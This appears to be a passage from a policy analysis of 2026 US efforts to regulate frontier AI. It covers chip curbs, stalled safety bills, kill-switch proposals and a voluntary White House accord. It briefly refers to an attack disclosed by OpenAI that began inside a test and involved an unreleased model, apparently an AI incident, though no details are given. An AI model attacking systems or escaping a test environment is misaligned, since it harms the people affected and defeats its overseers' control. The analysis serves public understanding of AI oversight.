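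Nvidia had defeated a similar provision in 2025 with help from the White House. The company's position weakened in November 2026, amid questions about its exports and its chief executive's relationship with a woman US officials suspected was a Chinese intelligence asset. The three measures had entered the debate months earlier, so the scandal could not have prompted them, though it probably made them harder to remove.

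Johnson and Jeffries both backed adding chip limits to the defence bill, but Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, also had to agree. He did so on 3 December. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that Scott was the last lawmaker whose approval the package needed. A few days earlier, the effort had depended on Scott, who is neither a party leader nor especially associated with AI.

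Before the measures become law, both houses have to pass the defence bill, which they have done every year for half a century, and Trump has to sign it. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution told Marketplace that Trump wants the bill's military spending too much to refuse to sign it (*The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales*, 2026). Trump has also said he opposes selling China the chips the measures would affect most.

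The final terms may be milder than those in earlier drafts. Lau and colleagues describe a version of the AI Overwatch Act with a permanent ban on selling the most advanced chips to China, while Eastland describes a ban of at least 18 months. Negotiators also softened the Match Act to let foreign companies service restricted machines with American permission.

These limits are only indirectly connected to catastrophic AI risk. They might slow Chinese developers, but they would not require an American company to test a model for loss of control. Their appeal to Johnson likely comes from his fear of losing to China, which was also his reason for refusing an emergency session.

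### Why Congress passed no law on frontier safety

The simplest explanation is that gatekeepers stopped it. Johnson controlled the House floor and wanted no emergency legislation, and Trump could veto any bill that reached him. Johnson did plan a vote on a narrower subject, a data-centre bill, for the same short September session.

In the Senate, Thune controlled the floor and Cruz controlled the committee. Both were working on a safety bill, but they still didn't have one that Klobuchar would accept. Trump's hostility may have made Republicans less willing to compromise, since there is little point in making concessions for a bill the president will veto. However, the public record shows that the sponsors' negotiations failed before anyone with the power to block a bill had to use it.

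Disagreement over remedies better explains what happened in the Senate, and it would probably have caused trouble in the House too. The main proposals differ on who should be in charge.

| Proposal | Main requirement | Who would run it |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Obernolte and Trahan) | Safety plans, incident reports and outside audits | Commerce Department |
| AI Kill Switch Act (Lieu and Moran) | Ability to shut systems down, on government orders if necessary | Department of Homeland Security |
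| Kennedy's bill | A kill switch | The companies |
| Hawley and Blumenthal's bill | A federal testing programme that covers loss of control | Energy Department |
| American AI Security Act (Gottheimer and Lawler) | Government review before release | NSA, under Commerce Department rules |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (Sanders and Casar) | No superintelligence, and a pause in advanced development | A new agency |

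The choice of agency affects which committee gets the bill and how much the public can see. Trahan said in September that responsibility should belong to the Commerce Department, where people could watch, rather than the national security apparatus. The American AI Security Act would assign the reviews to the NSA.

Democrats had been divided since at least June, when Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026) reported that some were moving towards compromise with Republicans and others towards sweeping regulation. By mid-November, Khanna was also planning a bill with criminal penalties for people who deploy unauthorised AI systems, according to Crowell & Moring.

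The kill-switch bill gives some support to Johnson's warning about haste. Lieu and Moran introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the bill covers systems that a company offers to others, and incidents outside structured testing. The attack began inside a test and involved an unreleased model, so the bill might not have applied to the incident that prompted it. Congress could fix this gap during a few weeks of hearings, but might have missed it in an emergency session.

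The calendar mattered in September, when the House had four working days left and Thune and Klobuchar had not published a text. But Johnson, who as Speaker has a large say in the calendar, chose not to call members back in October. Congress also had time for other subjects after the election. On 9 November the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance a bill with protections for electricity customers against data centre costs, and negotiators then finished the chip measures. Lieu wanted the kill-switch bill passed in the same weeks, but it was still in committee in late November.

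**Party conflict** probably mattered mainly because of timing. In September, several House Democrats were already discussing what they would do with a majority in 2027, and a party that expects to control the agenda in four months has less reason to compromise. Suspicion also grew among Republicans. Cruz and the White House adviser David Sacks shared posts about whether Coxon had coordinated with nonprofits that warn about AI catastrophe and give money to liberal causes. Coxon said the decision to leave was his own. Still, four of the six proposals in the table have a lead sponsor from each party, so the parties did not oppose each other on everything.

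The evidence on **industry lobbying** is mixed. Truthout's *Democrats Backed by Industry Super PACs Are Writing the Party’s AI Plan*, which is openly critical of the industry, reports that a political action committee called Leading the Future had $100 million and spent over $8 million against Alex Bores, who wrote New York's AI safety law. Candidates elsewhere would have noticed this spending. But the same committee endorsed Josh Gottheimer in April, and he went on to co-sponsor the bill for compulsory NSA reviews, though it lets a developer release its model if the government misses its deadline, which companies would like. The Hindustan Times article reports that industry groups also spent much of their money on one-sided races and sometimes cancelled each other out. Lobbying may have made legislators more cautious, but no published account links it to the breakdown of the Senate talks.

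The best explanation differs between the chambers. Johnson's refusal was enough to prevent a House vote in September, while in the Senate the sponsors' failure to agree was enough to prevent one. Replacing Johnson with someone sympathetic would not have produced a law that month, because the two houses had no agreed bill to pass.

The coming year should help separate these explanations. If a Democratic House passes a frontier safety bill in the first half of 2027, control of the floor was probably the main obstacle in that chamber. If it can't, even with a Democratic Speaker and committee chairs, disagreement over remedies will look more important. Trump's veto power doesn't affect this test, since the House can pass a bill that he then rejects.

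### Whether public alarm helped produce the accord

The timing suggests that public attention contributed to the accord. Trump signed it three weeks after Coxon's warning, and the White House meeting began as Johnson's response to calls for legislation. Trump could have asked the same companies for an accord in the spring, when his Treasury secretary was worried about Mythos, but he settled for a voluntary review. By late September, an election was five weeks away and AI was in the news every day.

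There were other causes too. The Hugging Face attack had given officials a reason to act before Coxon said anything. The companies were also more willing than usual. Amodei had publicly called for slower development, Sam Altman and Elon Musk had quickly agreed with him, and a voluntary accord appeals to companies that fear a law. If the accord mostly records what they were ready to do anyway, getting it took little pressure.

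The alarm also began with a small group of insiders. Coxon and his former colleagues reached legislators and reporters within a day, well before pollsters could measure any change among voters. The November exit polls found that many voters cared about AI in some form, but they can't show that Trump was responding to voters in September. He may have been responding to chief executives, falling share prices or nervousness in his party.

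Public alarm therefore seems a likely reason for the accord's timing and the president's personal involvement, but it does not explain the terms well. The administration had preferred voluntary measures since June, and Johnson was recommending self-policing two weeks before the companies agreed to it. Most of the legislators who raised the alarm wanted legal duties, which the accord does not include.

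Several hours before the lunch, Everett and Gold reported that the Senate talks had stalled, so the accord did not cause the standstill. But the accord could make the talks harder to revive if Republicans can now say that the companies have already agreed to controls.

### Announcements and obligations

Most of what the federal government announced in 2026 imposes no duty on the companies that build frontier models.

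| Measure | Duty on the government | Duty on companies |
|---|---|---|
| Testing agreements, from spring | Whatever each agreement says | Only what each developer accepts |
| Executive order, 2 June | Agencies had to design a benchmark and a voluntary review | None to submit a model |
| Voluntary review, August | Runs the review if a developer joins | None |
| White House accord, 29 September | None that a court would enforce | None that a court would enforce |
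| Super Intelligence Force, 4 October | Clayton answers to the president | None |
| Commerce Department chip rule, 16 November | Enforces the rule | Limits Chinese developers' use of restricted chips in overseas data centres |
| Chip provisions in the defence bill | None yet | None yet |

The accord may have slightly more force than its text provides. The Federal Trade Commission already applies consumer protection law to companies' claims about AI safety, according to The National Law Review. If a company advertises that it follows the accord but secretly doesn't, the commission might be able to treat that as deception. This would depend on what the company had said and whether the commission chose to pursue the case.

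The chip rule is the only measure in the table that already restricts companies without their consent. The Commerce Department issued it at the direction of the National Security Council and the Treasury, whose secretary had been worried about advanced AI since April. The rule closes a loophole that let Chinese developers rent restricted chips abroad. American developers can still train and release a frontier model without first showing it to any federal agency.
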